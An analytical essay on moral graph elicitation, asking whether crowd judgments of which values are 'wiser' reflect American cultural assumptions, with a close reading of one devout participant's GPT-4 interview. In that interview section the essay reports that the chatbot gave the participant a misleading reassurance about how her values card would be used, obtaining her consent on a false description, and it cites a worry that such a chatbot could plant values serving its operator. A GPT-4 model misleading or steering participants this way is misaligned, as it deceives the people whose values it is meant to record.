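# Whether crowd judgments of wiser values carry a culturally particular idea of moral progress

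## What it means to call one value wiser than another, and why culture might decide the answer

Companies that train AI systems have to decide what those systems should treat as good behavior, and some researchers propose asking the public. In one proposal, participants read a short story about a person who used to live by one value and now lives by another, then say whether the person became wiser (yes, no or not sure). Values that do well in these comparisons get priority in shaping how the AI responds.

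Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, call the procedure moral graph elicitation, and they tried it on 500 Americans. In one of their stories, a person stops relying on discipline and comes to trust curiosity instead. Many readers will feel that this person has learned something, but critics suspect that the feeling comes from where those readers grew up.

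A *value upgrade* is a move from one value to another, in a given situation, that counts as a gain in wisdom. An *upgrade judgment* is a person's answer when asked whether someone who moved from one value to another became wiser. The *upgrade direction* is the kind of value that upgrades tend to lead toward. If readers consistently say that people who leave obedience for self-direction became wiser, and that people who go the other way did not, the upgrade direction is toward self-direction, whether or not any reader had that in mind.

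Klingefjord and colleagues, following the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor, define values narrowly as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend checks that it is open and quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the second criterion points to a value, because it reflects something the person cherishes.

### Wiser, preferred and popular

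People can prefer a thing without thinking it better. In *All Things Considered* (2004), the philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes what a person most strongly prefers from what that person has most reason to prefer. A smoker's craving for cigarettes, for example, gives no reason to think that smoking is good. Klingefjord and colleagues therefore do not want participants to vote for whichever value they happen to like. They also want to exclude what they call shifts in focus, as when a parent who used to care about sparking a child's curiosity now cares about a healthy family environment. That parent has decided that something different matters but, by their account, has not become wiser, because the newer value does not serve the older one's purpose any better.

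Popularity is harder to exclude. Klingefjord and colleagues object to a plain vote on values because it would pick the most widely held one, "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". But they also rely on a majority, since they draw an arrow from one value to another only when most participants agree that the move was a gain. A value that few people hold can win if many people read the story and conclude that its holder has learned something. This protects unusual values from being outvoted simply for being unusual, but not from a majority that shares one picture of what a wise person looks like.

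### How a value can improve on another

Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second there. They describe two ways this can happen, one taken from Taylor and the other from Chang.

Taylor argues that a new view improves on an old one when it corrects an error or omission. In *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989), he describes Pete, who screams at his parents, bullies his younger siblings and always feels cheated. Pete has half-consciously assumed that the family owes him more because he is the eldest. Once he sees that he believes this, he can't go on believing it, and his behavior changes. Taylor thinks Pete can be confident that he has grown because he reached his new view by clearing up a confusion. Resolving a contradiction or noticing a consideration he had ignored would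 also justify that confidence. Taylor claims only that the new view is better than the old one, and some further view may be better than both.

The idea of a more comprehensive value comes from Chang. Suppose a philosophy department has two candidates, one more original and the other clearer and better on history. Chang argues that the department can weigh these merits only because it has some idea of philosophical talent that includes them all, and that this larger value determines how much each merit counts. She thinks the larger value often has no name. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) applies the idea to honesty and tact. Someone torn between the two might arrive at respect for the person they are talking to, which explains when to be blunt and when to hold back.

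Edelman and colleagues compare their approach to a grammar. It constrains how people can express and relate their values but is supposed to leave the content open, so that it imposes no single vision of a good life. That may be true of the definition, but applying it still leaves plenty of room for culture. Someone has to decide which considerations Pete was neglecting and come up with the larger value. If that value is family harmony rather than respect for the individual listener, honesty will get a different weight.

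The question that participants answer also does not fully match the definition. Taylor and Chang describe how a person's own reasons develop, whereas a participant in the trial judges a fictional stranger from a paragraph of text. Klingefjord and colleagues admit they cannot guarantee that participants use "wiser" in the defined sense. Taylor's standard is stricter in another respect. Drawing on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, he says that a real gain is asymmetric, meaning that one can tell a convincing story of the move in one direction but not an equally convincing one in reverse. A participant's yes to the forward story does not test whether the reverse would be equally convincing.

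### WEIRD samples

Psychology gives solid grounds for suspecting that culture influences judgments of which values are wiser. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The Weirdest People in the World?*, introduced the acronym WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Psychologists had been drawing conclusions about people in general from a narrow sample. In a survey the paper cites of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, 96% of subjects came from Western industrialized countries with 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States. When Henrich and colleagues compared WEIRD subjects with other populations, on matters from visual illusions to moral reasoning, the WEIRD subjects were often outliers.

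A representative sample of Americans is better than a sample of undergraduates, the subjects of much of that literature, but it still covers only one country, and an unusual one. Henrich and colleagues, who worked in Canada, describe Canadians as highly unusual in the same ways as Americans, though perhaps slightly less so, at least in their individualism.

Henrich and colleagues leave personal values out of their review because researchers already expect those to vary from place to place. That exclusion does not clearly cover upgrade judgments. They are about values, but a person who says "she became wiser" is claiming more than "I like her new outlook". A designer who builds a widely used AI on such answers also assumes that they hold for people outside the sample, which is the kind of generalization that Henrich and colleagues want researchers to defend with evidence.

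Differences between countries need careful interpretation, though. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suggest that people in different societies may play economic games differently because they interpret the situation differently, rather than because of a deep psychological difference. Readers could also interpret a story about a change of values differently. A reader abroad who answers no may agree entirely about what wisdom is but have a different idea of what the father in the story was trying to do.

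### The conservative objection

Conservatives who follow Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution, hold that customs carry knowledge which the people who live by them can't fully put into words. They object that upgrade judgments discount inherited and tacit goods. For example, a woman might keep the Sabbath because her mother did, and later keep only the parts she finds meaningful. One sentence in a short story is enough to describe what she gained. But she might have given up a day that she and her neighbors shared regardless of anyone's mood, and she may not realize she had it until it is gone.

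If conservatives are right, moves from an inherited practice toward a stated reason should get many yes votes, and moves back toward the practice should get few. The gap should shrink when the writer of the story explains what the practice did for people.

Taylor concedes part of the conservative case. He thinks that people who come to see their own culture as one among many gain real understanding, but "may lose something valuable" that only an unreflecting life provides. A conservative will ask why the loss doesn't count against the gain. Taylor also reports that to radical reformers, arguing from what a person already accepts looks like "a formula for conservatism". When a participant can't explain a value directly, the chatbot that Klingefjord and colleagues use for interviews can ask about personal memories and admired people. This gives the method some access to tacit goods, but whatever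 stays unsaid after the interview can't enter the comparison.

### The communitarian objection

Communitarians such as the American philosopher Michael Sandel argue that much liberal thought rests on the idea of a self that stands apart from its aims and chooses among them. On their view, a daughter or a citizen finds many of her commitments already in place, and they are part of who she is. They would say that anyone who asks whether a person became wiser by leaving one value for another assumes that people can give up values and adopt others.

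This predicts instead that readers should favor stories in which a character comes to own her choices over stories in which she grows into a role she never chose, especially where people think of themselves as independent individuals. There is some evidence that cultures differ in this way. Henrich and colleagues report that people in Western populations are far more likely to describe themselves by personality traits and attitudes, and less likely to do so by roles and relationships. They also cite an experiment in which European-American children worked longer and performed better on a task when they had made trivial choices about it themselves. Asian-American children were just as motivated when someone they trusted had made the choices. These findings don't measure what anyone considers wise, but they probably bear on it.

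The definition is less vulnerable to communitarian criticism than it looks. Taylor, whom readers often class as a communitarian, insists that moral goals have a claim on people whether or not they want them. On his view, someone who stops caring about cruelty has a defect, while someone who stops wanting an ice cream does not. The definition allows for this, because people can choose by a criterion they did not choose. Communitarian criticism is stronger against the stories and the people who judge them.

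The communitarian objection is easily confused with the conservative one, but the two sometimes lead to different judgments. Suppose a man gives up the solitary, self-reliant life he learned from his father to join a new cooperative with a written charter. A communitarian could be pleased for him, while a conservative would want to know what his father's way of life had protected.

### The relativist objection

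Relativists hold that one value is wiser than another only by some society's standard. American readers apply an American standard, and readers elsewhere would apply their own. Relativists should therefore expect each society to judge coherently which values are wiser, but some of these judgments to be reversed from one society to another. They should also expect that argument between the societies would not change either side's judgments.

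Relativism's prediction is the least testable, because a relativist could say that societies that agree on which values are wiser happen to share a standard, and an opponent could say that when societies make opposite judgments, somebody is wrong.

Taylor grants that relativism "still has something going for it", and he doubts that modern people understand at all what human sacrifice meant to the Aztecs. He advises trying arguments case by case. He sees no way to argue with people who treat family honor as ultimate and attribute foreign ideas of honor to the foreigners' depravity. But once they take those ideas seriously, and notice that honor has to fit with their religion's other demands, they can start to ask what true honor is. A relativist can reply that what counts as a confusion, or as a demand that honor must meet, may itself depend on the society. This worry is close to MacIntyre's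 thesis that standards of good reasoning belong to traditions. Taylor's examples show that people can reason their way to a new view, but not that everyone would have to accept the reasoning.

### Where a judgment comes from and whether it is true

Americans may be right to approve of the move from discipline to curiosity even if they approve because American schools, films and therapists taught them to. People also learn from their society that germs cause disease. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to infer that a belief is false from how someone came to hold it.

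The history of a belief sometimes supports it. Taylor discusses the public torture and execution of a parricide in the mid-eighteenth century, which would horrify most Westerners today. He argues that this horror developed in a particular civilization, partly through the collapse of an older picture of the cosmos, in which a terrible crime had to be punished with a terrible spectacle to restore the balance. If people had good reason to abandon that picture, they also had some reason to give the criminal's suffering more weight.

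A judgment's origin can still weaken it as evidence. If participants would have said yes whether or not the move was a gain, their yes is little evidence that it was. And if 500 people all absorbed the same lesson, their answers are weaker evidence than 500 independent judgments would be.

Cultural differences pose a more direct threat to the claim to speak for people who were not asked. Klingefjord and colleagues say that a target for AI behavior is legitimate only if the people affected by the AI recognize and endorse the values in it. A user in Lagos is affected but had no part in the trial, so she has not endorsed the American participants' judgment about curiosity, even if it is correct. The three researchers acknowledge that they don't yet know how well the process works in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

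### Direction, particularity and error

The charge that upgrade judgments are "culturally biased" thus contains several claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

To find out whether the upgrades have a consistent direction, someone has to sort them by kind and count them. They might lead toward self-direction in questions about careers and toward loyalty in questions about aging parents, in which case they would have no overall direction to object to.

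We can only tell whether the direction is culturally particular by comparing how people in different societies judge the same moves, provided they understand those moves in the same way.

*Is the direction mistaken?* No survey can settle this. It takes moral argument, of the sort that Taylor describes or some better sort.

Someone can answer yes to one of these questions without having to answer yes to the next. Nearly every ancient society accepted slavery, so a view can be close to universal and still be wrong. One society may also notice something before the others do, in which case its view is right even though it is culturally particular.

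The objectors also need to show different things. Conservatives must show that the judgments lean in one direction and that this lean is an error. They don't need to show that it is particular to one culture, since a bias toward goods that fit into a short story might affect readers anywhere. Cultural particularity is central to the communitarian objection, because communitarians say that the judges bring one culture's idea of the self to the task. Relativists need it too, and they won't accept the question of error until someone specifies whose standard will decide it.

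## How 500 Americans built the first moral graph

The main data on whether upgrades lean in a consistent direction come from one trial in 2023, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paid for. That year OpenAI invited proposals for democratic ways to decide how AI should behave. According to its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), it chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000. One team was the Meaning Alignment Institute, the research organization of Joe Edelman and Oliver Klingefjord. Their co-author Ryan Lowe worked at OpenAI during most of the project.

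Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in studies, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation, but not by religion or income. OpenAI reports that some of the ten teams found people recruited online to be more optimistic about AI, and that the optimists were more enthusiastic about how AI models behave. Such optimism would probably affect the satisfaction scores in this trial more than its judgments of wisdom.

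### From an opinion to a values card

Klingefjord and colleagues deliberately chose three divisive questions that a user might ask ChatGPT, and each participant picked one. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent wants better behavior from a ten-year-old who spends all his time at the computer and refuses to do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters had when they stormed the US Capitol in 2021.

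GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider when it answers. People usually started with a rule or a slogan, and the chatbot kept asking what they pay attention to when making such choices themselves. It then wrote a *values card* with a title, a one-line summary and a short list of what a person with this value attends to. The list separates values that share a name. Two people may both say they value honesty, but if one looks for gaps in the evidence and the other for words that a listener could misread, they would get different cards. The participant could edit the card until it seemed right, and 97% of participants ended up with one.

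Many people care about nearly the same thing, so the software removed duplicates. It used numerical representations of meaning to compare each new card with a pool of existing ones. It then prompted a language model to check whether similar cards would direct a person's attention to exactly the same things. If so, the participant saw the existing card instead. Ninety-five percent of participants said the resulting card represented them well. Still, the first person to express a value effectively chose the wording for everyone who later expressed the same one, and only the remaining cards entered the comparisons.

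Participants also saw six cards and marked the ones that would be wise to apply to their question. They approved 38.3% of the cards from other questions and 38.2% of the cards from their own, which Klingefjord and colleagues take as evidence that the cards carry over to new situations. But the software had picked the six cards partly for their similarity to the participant's own value, so the cards from other questions resembled something the participant cared about. People may also approve of the same considerate manner whatever the user has asked.

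### From stories to edges

For the comparisons that followed, the software grouped values when one could plausibly be a wiser version of another, and GPT-4 wrote the story, or *transition story*, for each pair it selected. Each participant read three stories alongside the cards. The median participant took 15 minutes to finish the whole process, including the interview.

The software chose three stories close to each participant's own value. This probably made the answers better informed, since people mostly judged moves near their own concerns. But the people who judged a given move may not have resembled the country, even though the 500 participants as a group did. For example, religious participants were probably more likely to see a move between two religious values.

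Klingefjord and colleagues call each arrow that a majority of readers approved an *edge*, and the whole network a *moral graph*. Formally, a moral graph is a collection G = (S, C, U, V, E):

- S is the set of scenarios, meaning situations in which it is unclear how a language model should behave. The trial had three.
- C is the set of contexts, short phrases for a morally relevant feature of a scenario, such as "when advising someone in distress".
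- U is the set of users, here the 500 participants.
- V is the set of values that remain after the removal of duplicates.
- E is the set of edges. Each edge holds for one context and points from one value to another that a user considers wiser there.

The procedure is a function, MGE: (S, U) → (C, V, E), that takes scenarios and users and returns contexts, values and edges. The definition counts a single user's judgment as an edge, but the graph from the trial shows only edges with broad agreement. A language model helped the users produce the outputs by writing the contexts and stories and wording the cards.

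### How the ranking picks a winner

To train an AI on the graph, a developer would identify the context of a conversation, look up the top-ranked value for that context, and reward responses that follow its card. The ranking method therefore affects which values the AI learns.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* (Edelman and Klingefjord, August 2023) explains the idea with three people. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Since Alice trusts Betty's judgment on this subject, we could count Alice as supporting Carla's value too. To count support this way, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm Google's founders developed to rank web pages.

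A value's score is the share of time that someone wandering around the graph would spend there. At each step she follows an outgoing arrow with probability 0.85, a common choice for what is called the damping factor, and otherwise jumps to a value at random. If no arrow leads out of a value, she always jumps at random.

Suppose one context has four values. A and C each point to B, and B points to D. The wanderer reaches A and C only by random jumps, so they have the same score, r. B gets r from random jumps plus 0.85 of the scores of A and C, which makes 2.7r. D gets r plus 0.85 of B's score, which makes about 3.3r. The four scores add up to 100%, so A and C have about 12.5% each, B has 33.8%, and D wins with 41.2%, although D has one incoming edge and B has two.

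Klingefjord and colleagues want it to work this way. They compare PageRank to filling an unusual job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the referrals, which should turn up a better candidate than a direct vote. But a single edge can change the winner. If a few readers of the story about B and D had answered no, leaving no majority, there would be no edge between them. D would then fall to 17.5%, level with A and C, and B would win with 47.4%.

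A small bias can therefore have a large effect if it recurs at every edge. Suppose five values for choosing a career range from following a parent's wishes to following one's own passion, each slightly more self-directed than the one before, and 55% of readers approve each step. Under a majority rule, 55% produces the same arrow as 95%, so the graph is a chain of four arrows. The passion end gets 30.1% of the score and the parental end 8.1%. Nobody has compared the two ends directly, and some readers who approved a single step might well reject the whole change. If GPT-4 had written the stories in the opposite direction and 55% had approved those steps, the two scores would be reversed.

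PageRank doesn't create a cultural bias, but it can amplify a mild one enough to produce a clear winner. If readers are slightly better than chance at recognizing wisdom, it will tend to amplify that too, because the calculation is the same whatever leads readers to favor one value over another.

Edelman and Klingefjord anticipated part of this problem. In August 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute warned of a possible trade-off between democratic legitimacy and wisdom, and proposed an adjustable setting for how far the ranking should go beyond the values people had voted for directly. Klingefjord and colleagues also acknowledge assuming "a level of transitivity", meaning that if D is wiser than B, and B is wiser than A, then D is wiser than A. They think this holds for at least one step and want more research on further steps.

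Klingefjord and colleagues do offer one piece of evidence that the ranking finds expertise. They searched the abortion interviews for participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, and found 60 conversations containing 20 different values. The most common, at 22%, was Informed Autonomy. As edges from more participants came in, Informed Autonomy rose to the top of the PageRank order, but it slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. The researchers conclude that the values of people with relevant experience can rise in the ranking without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts are.

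They may be right, but a critic who suspects that American readers favor self-direction would have predicted the same winner. A better test would use a question on which the experienced people lean toward duty or deference.

### Results

The trial produced 85 values and 100 edges. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process (4 or 5 on a five-point scale), 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants.

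For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two studies of 300 Americans each on Pol.is, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They modeled the studies on Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project that used Pol.is to write principles for a chatbot. The moral graph did better on every question about legitimacy that they considered relevant.

Participants also saw where their own value had ended up, next to one value that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that the position was fair. Klingefjord and colleagues describe this figure in the main text as the share of participants who found their value's place fair, but in an appendix as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorse the winning value ahead of their own. The second claim is much stronger, because someone can think it fair that her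 value lost, given how people voted, and still think that the voters were wrong.

The graph had only one small cycle, a ring of values in which participants judged each value wiser than the one before. Klingefjord and colleagues treat the scarcity of cycles as a sign that the graph is coherent. They also expect cycles to alert the organizers if two groups use the process to fight for their own interests, since the groups' votes should then point in opposite directions. This check can't reveal a leaning that everyone shares, because it would push all the votes in the same direction.

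Finding only one cycle is weaker evidence than it sounds. The graph averaged little more than one edge per value, so it had fewer places for a contradiction to appear than a dense graph would. The builders' rules, at least as they first described them, also made cycles less likely.

### Two descriptions of the edges

Edelman and Klingefjord published that first description, the Meaning Alignment Institute's report *OpenAI x DFT*, in October 2023. It differs from the 2024 paper on how the edges were created and how many there were.

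In the October version, readers could answer that the person in the story had become wiser, had become less wise, or had moved to an unrelated or parallel concern, or they could say they were unsure. The builders discarded an edge if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were spread widely across the four options (high entropy). They also left out edges that would create a loop. Of the 71 potential edges with enough votes to consider, they dropped two because people disagreed about the direction.

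In the paper, Klingefjord and colleagues describe three possible answers (yes, no and not sure) and require only a majority. They report 100 edges and leaving out unresolved conflicts about 4% of the time. Two out of 71 is just under 3%, so the disagreement rates are close, but the totals are not. A looser rule or more votes would let in more edges, but neither account explains why the totals differ.

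The October rules guard against bias better. They would probably stop the 55% tilt in the career example, as long as a good share of the other 45% thought the person had become less wise, but they wouldn't stop a tilt that nearly everyone in the sample shares. The fourth answer would also be useful to a conservative critic, because a reader who answers no under the paper's version might think that the person has lost wisdom or merely that she has turned to a different matter.

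### The argument from convergence

Edelman and Klingefjord expected people to be surprised that Americans could agree on anything about abortion. Their explanation is that people disagree less about values than about slogans and policies. As an example, the Meaning Alignment Institute cites the World Values Survey, in which people around the world disagree about whether we depend too much on science and not enough on faith. The survey doesn't cover what ways of living people think faith or science protects, and Edelman and Klingefjord suspect there might be much more agreement on that.

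The interviews are supposed to uncover the values behind participants' slogans. A participant who says that the girl should talk to a local religious leader may want her to have wise mentors. One who says "her body, her choice" may recognize that people have to live with their decisions. A supporter of one slogan can often see the point of the value behind the other.

Some remaining conflicts disappear once each value has its own context. For others, participants may find a *balancing value*, a larger value of the kind Chang describes that each side accepts as wiser than its own. The October report describes many cases in which a Republican and a Democrat started from different values and agreed on a third. If none of this works, the builders leave the conflict out of the graph.

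Klingefjord and colleagues have some evidence that the interviews don't simply talk people out of their views. They used a prompt to rate how ideological each participant's first message was, then compared the ratings with participants' later answers on whether the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. They found no correlation, so participants who started out more ideological felt as well represented as the others.

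The agreement is narrower in one respect than it first appears. People who disagree about the right answer can often agree on how to treat the person asking. The participants agreed about what a chatbot should consider when it advises a frightened girl, but according to the October report, they still had different views about abortion.

The interviews may also lose something when they turn a slogan into a value. In one of the paper's examples, the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" becomes a value about finding people with more wisdom and life experience, who can help the girl get perspective. Many secular readers would endorse that. But a believer may follow a religious leader because she thinks he has authority, not just experience. If the interview drops the authority, the two sides will converge partly because the claim they disagreed about is gone. The Meaning Alignment Institute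 concedes in a footnote that a rule doesn't always have a value beneath it, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the participant. In those cases, we learn little about the slogan from agreement on the card.

The participants' satisfaction partly answers this concern, since they could have rejected their cards and mostly didn't. But even if every card were faithful, the participants may have converged because humans share values at a deep level or because Americans do. A sample from one country can't distinguish between these explanations.

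### Outside the United States

Klingefjord and colleagues say they used only American participants because of the cost, so they did not run the study in countries such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

Some of the Meaning Alignment Institute's worries about such countries are practical. Before the trial, it considered what would happen if the interviews worked better for Europeans and Americans than for Nigerians. People with better English or more education might produce better cards, and others might get frustrated and drop out. The process also asks people to examine their motives and put them into words, which could favor those who are used to doing so. These problems could distort a global graph even if people everywhere had the same idea of wisdom. A foreign trial would therefore have to show that the interviews work there before anyone could conclude much from the edges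 of its graph.

In October 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute planned a graph with participants from around the world and 100 cases instead of three. It estimated that participants and computing alone would cost $50,000. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a run of the procedure with human participants that was larger than the first or took place outside the United States.

The follow-up work that appeared relied on language models for its data. *Wise AI*, a grant proposal by Klingefjord, described the next step as generating synthetic data based on the same theories of moral learning and training a model on it, with paid workers evaluating the result. The Meaning Alignment Institute also listed a large synthetic moral graph among its funded projects. It was still seeking money for another proposed graph, made by people, for the debate over housing in San Francisco.

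One product of this work is the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B* (2024), a small English-language model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. To make its training data, the developers used a series of prompts to have a language model identify what deserved attention in each user's situation and then write a response. They caution that the model's understanding of values is based on synthetic data and may not match real ethical considerations. The model also can't show whether people in Lagos or Abu Dhabi would draw the same arrows as the 500 Americans.

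## A devout participant's interview and the stories a language model wrote

Klingefjord and colleagues published one interview from the trial in full. The participant had picked the question from the Christian girl considering an abortion, and her answer got the highest ideology score of all the answers to that question. The researchers present the conversation as evidence that the chatbot can find a personal value behind even a very ideological opening. Readers can also use it to check how much of a religious conviction ends up on a values card.

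### The interview

The participant wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want and not have the abortion. She said that life is sacred to God and that the baby feels pain and has a soul. "You would be committing murder," she wrote. The chatbot replied that she seemed to value life as sacred and to believe in following religious teachings. It asked for a personal story about a decision based on these values.

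She argued instead that God commanded people not to kill, that people in ancient times also had ways to abort babies, and that God never exempted babies from the law. The chatbot said that her faith clearly influenced her values and asked again about a difficult decision and what she had paid attention to when she made it.

This time she told a story from college, when she was already a Christian and once thought she was pregnant. She would have had an abortion, because she was more concerned about herself. The chatbot described her as torn between her situation and her faith, though she had not said that. When it asked what stood out to her now, she said she had matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice.

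The chatbot suggested that she valued maturation and reflection, and asked which feelings, thoughts or moments stood out. She recalled how scared and worried she had been, and said that she thinks of how others would feel and that back then she had not fully considered the outcome of her actions. The chatbot summed this up as attention to her own fear and worry, to other people's feelings and to outcomes. She then returned to the Bible, which she said tells Christians what to do in just about any circumstance. The chatbot asked whether consulting it made her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she said yes to both.

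Then she saw her card, titled "Religious Adherence". It says that ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs, and it lists four things to pay attention to:

- moments when faith steers one of the user's decisions
- the sense of loyalty and blessing that comes from keeping religious principles
- conduct that fits what the user believes
- what follows if the user fails to live by it

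She approved, as long as the user was a Christian. She explained that the Bible says other religions are false, so encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot answered that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide interactions with all users. She still said no, because she could not encourage anyone to follow a false god. The chatbot then asked her to think only of her own interactions with ChatGPT. She accepted the card, "but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

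### What the card kept and what it lost

The card kept more of her outlook than a critic might expect. It is about adherence, mentions loyalty, and treats the consequences of disobedience as real. It doesn't imply that she would be better off with a looser, more private spirituality.

However, the card omits both the unborn child and God's authority. Her first message was about a being with a soul whom someone might kill, while the card is about a user and that user's beliefs. She thinks the girl should obey because God has commanded it, whereas under the card, ChatGPT should help people do whatever their own religion requires. An atheist who cares about religious freedom could fully endorse that instruction, but the participant explicitly rejected it. The value on the card is therefore arguably different from hers, not just a milder version of it.

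Some of the vocabulary isn't hers either. She had not mentioned loyalty or blessing before the card appeared, and the chatbot brought up feelings first. The software may have reused the card from another participant, though the transcript doesn't show whether it did.

The chatbot's reassurance is a more serious problem. The conversation had opened with a request for help working out how ChatGPT should respond to questions like the girl's. The Meaning Alignment Institute said it wanted one model that would work across ideological groups and cultures. A developer who trained a model on the graph could therefore use her card for religious users of any faith, which is what she objected to. Perhaps nobody planned the reassurance and GPT-4 improvised it, but she gave her final consent after hearing a misleading description of the project.

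The transcript contains no revised card that includes her condition. Her card later lost to one about personal growth in faith. She said she had once been ready to have an abortion, so she was probably among the 60 people Klingefjord and colleagues identified as having relevant experience. Her experience had led her toward obedience, although the most common value in that group was Informed Autonomy.

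One transcript can't show how often any of this happened. Klingefjord and colleagues deliberately chose a hard case, and most participants' meaning was probably less likely to be lost in translation.

### Where the language model shapes the graph

GPT-4 makes decisions at six points between a participant's first message and the finished graph, and participants have more control over some of these decisions than others.

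| Step | What the model decides | What participants can do |
|---|---|---|
| Slogans | Whether an answer is a slogan or rule that needs a deeper reason | Insist on the original answer |
| Card | The title, summary and list | Ask for changes |
| Duplicates | Whether two people's cards express the same value | Say how well the existing card represents them |
| Clusters | Which values could be wiser versions of one another | Nothing, since they see only the pairs it selects |
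| Contexts | Which feature of the situation the comparison is about | See the label when they vote |
| Stories | What the fictional person learned, and how | Vote no or not sure |

When a participant offers a slogan or a rule, the instructions suggest asking what good thing the rule is meant to enable. This works well for people who think rules serve purposes, but someone who believes abortion is wrong because God forbids it may have no honest answer.

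Klingefjord and colleagues define an ideological statement as one that aims to justify one social or political order over another. But their prompt for scoring participants' first messages also includes "strong normative judgments about the lives of others" and attempts to persuade. Calling an abortion murder counts as ideological under this prompt even if the speaker has no political order in mind. "Let her decide for herself" probably scores lower, although the person who says it may be just as committed. This suggests that the designers were more likely to see ideology in forbidding something than in allowing it. The researchers used the scores only for later analysis, so they did not affect this interview.

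The paper's examples of how slogans become values suggest the same thing. "Pro-choice" becomes encouraging the person to make her own choice and finding actions that affirm her autonomy, which is close to the original slogan, but the rule about following a religious leader loses the leader's authority. Participants did supply all of these criteria in their interviews. Two examples are too few to tell whether slogans about individual choice generally keep more of their meaning than slogans about obedience.

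Before the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute explained that a language model writes the cards partly because its wording helps people with different ideologies embrace the same card. This is reasonable if the goal is agreement, but it also gives the designers a reason to favor wording that omits whatever one side can't accept. The Institute itself warned, under the heading "Leading the Witness", that the chatbot might inspire people with cards that don't represent their true position, or even plant values that serve whoever runs the system.

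The written rules for merging duplicate cards are strict. The two cards must direct attention to the same things and be about equally detailed. Each author must feel that the other's card fully captures what she cares about, and both must regard any remaining difference as an oversight. But a language model makes the initial decision for both authors without asking either of them. The search for similar cards also compares only their lists, not their titles or summaries. A card about following Christ and a card about following one's own religion could have nearly identical lists.

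Participants cannot check how GPT-4 groups values into clusters. If it groups "Religious Adherence" only with gentler religious values, participants can judge it only against those. They would never see a story about a person who left "Informed Autonomy" for religious obedience, so they could not say whether that person became wiser.

### How GPT-4 writes a gain in wisdom

Once GPT-4 has a pair of values, it works through three questions before it writes the transition story:

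1. What meaningful thing are both values really about?
2. Given that shared thing, what has become clearer about the first value?
3. How do the relevant items on the first card apply to the new value?

Klingefjord and colleagues show GPT-4's intermediate answers for the move from discipline to curiosity. GPT-4 first wrote that the point of discipline was a sense of achievement and personal growth, and then that curiosity can drive both more powerfully than discipline alone. It went through the discipline card item by item, writing that inspiring examples can also come from curious people, that guiding someone toward their passions is better than strategies for discipline, and that following curiosity can bring an even more fulfilling sense of achievement. In the finished story, the narrator is exhausted and uninspired after pushing through routines. A conversation with a friend about astronomy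 then leads to hours of happy research.

The three questions follow Taylor and Chang's account of moral learning fairly closely, but they assume that learning has taken place. The second is about what became clearer, and none is about what the person might have lost. The first answer strongly affects the rest, because if discipline is really about personal growth, it has to compete with curiosity as a means to growth. Someone who values discipline because other people need to rely on her would name a different shared good, perhaps being useful, and curiosity might then look like the less complete value. GPT-4 added the exhaustion, which neither card mentions.

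In another of the paper's illustrations, someone who has had an experience stops following the Bible exactly. The woman in the interview moved in nearly the opposite direction. After a frightening experience in college, she came to think she had been selfish, and she now looks to the Bible for guidance. Both are recognizable stories of growth, and a competent writer could make either convincing.

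Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that bias in the model could affect the stories, and that researchers still need to find out how far a convincing story can sway participants. They suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' conversations, and the devout participant's conversation already contains one.

### The missing control

The obvious experiment is to keep the two cards and the context fixed and write two equally persuasive stories, one moving from discipline to curiosity and the other from curiosity to discipline. Researchers would then give each reader one story at random.

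The second story is easy to imagine. A man follows his curiosity wherever it leads and has a dozen unfinished projects. When his father falls ill, he has to give him his medicine at six every morning, whether or not he finds it interesting. After a few months, he notices that people trust him and that he can stay with a difficult question after the excitement has worn off. He concludes that discipline protects what he loved about curiosity. GPT-4's three questions can be answered as neatly with this story as with the original.

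Suppose 70% of readers approve the move from discipline to curiosity. What that figure means depends on how other readers respond to the reversed story:

- If only 20% approve the reverse, readers are responding to the values themselves, and the move passes something like Taylor's test of asymmetry. People in another country might still disagree.
- If 65% approve the reverse, a good story can sell either move, or each value supplies something that the other lacks. The majority rule would then draw two arrows in opposite directions, and neither should count as an upgrade.
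- If religious readers favor one direction and secular readers the other, the overall percentage conceals a disagreement between groups of Americans.

The experiment would also help with pairs missing from the graph. When readers reject a story, the pair gets no arrow, even if most readers would have approved the move in reverse. If GPT-4 tends to put duty or obedience at the start of a story, upgrades toward duty will be missing because nobody could vote for them.

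Matching the stories for persuasiveness is the difficult part, because American raters may find the reversed story less persuasive for the same cultural reasons the experiment is meant to detect. If the researchers keep improving that story until the ratings match, they may erase the effect. It would be better to match the stories on features such as length, a concrete episode and a clear benefit, and to have each one written by someone who has made that move in their own life.

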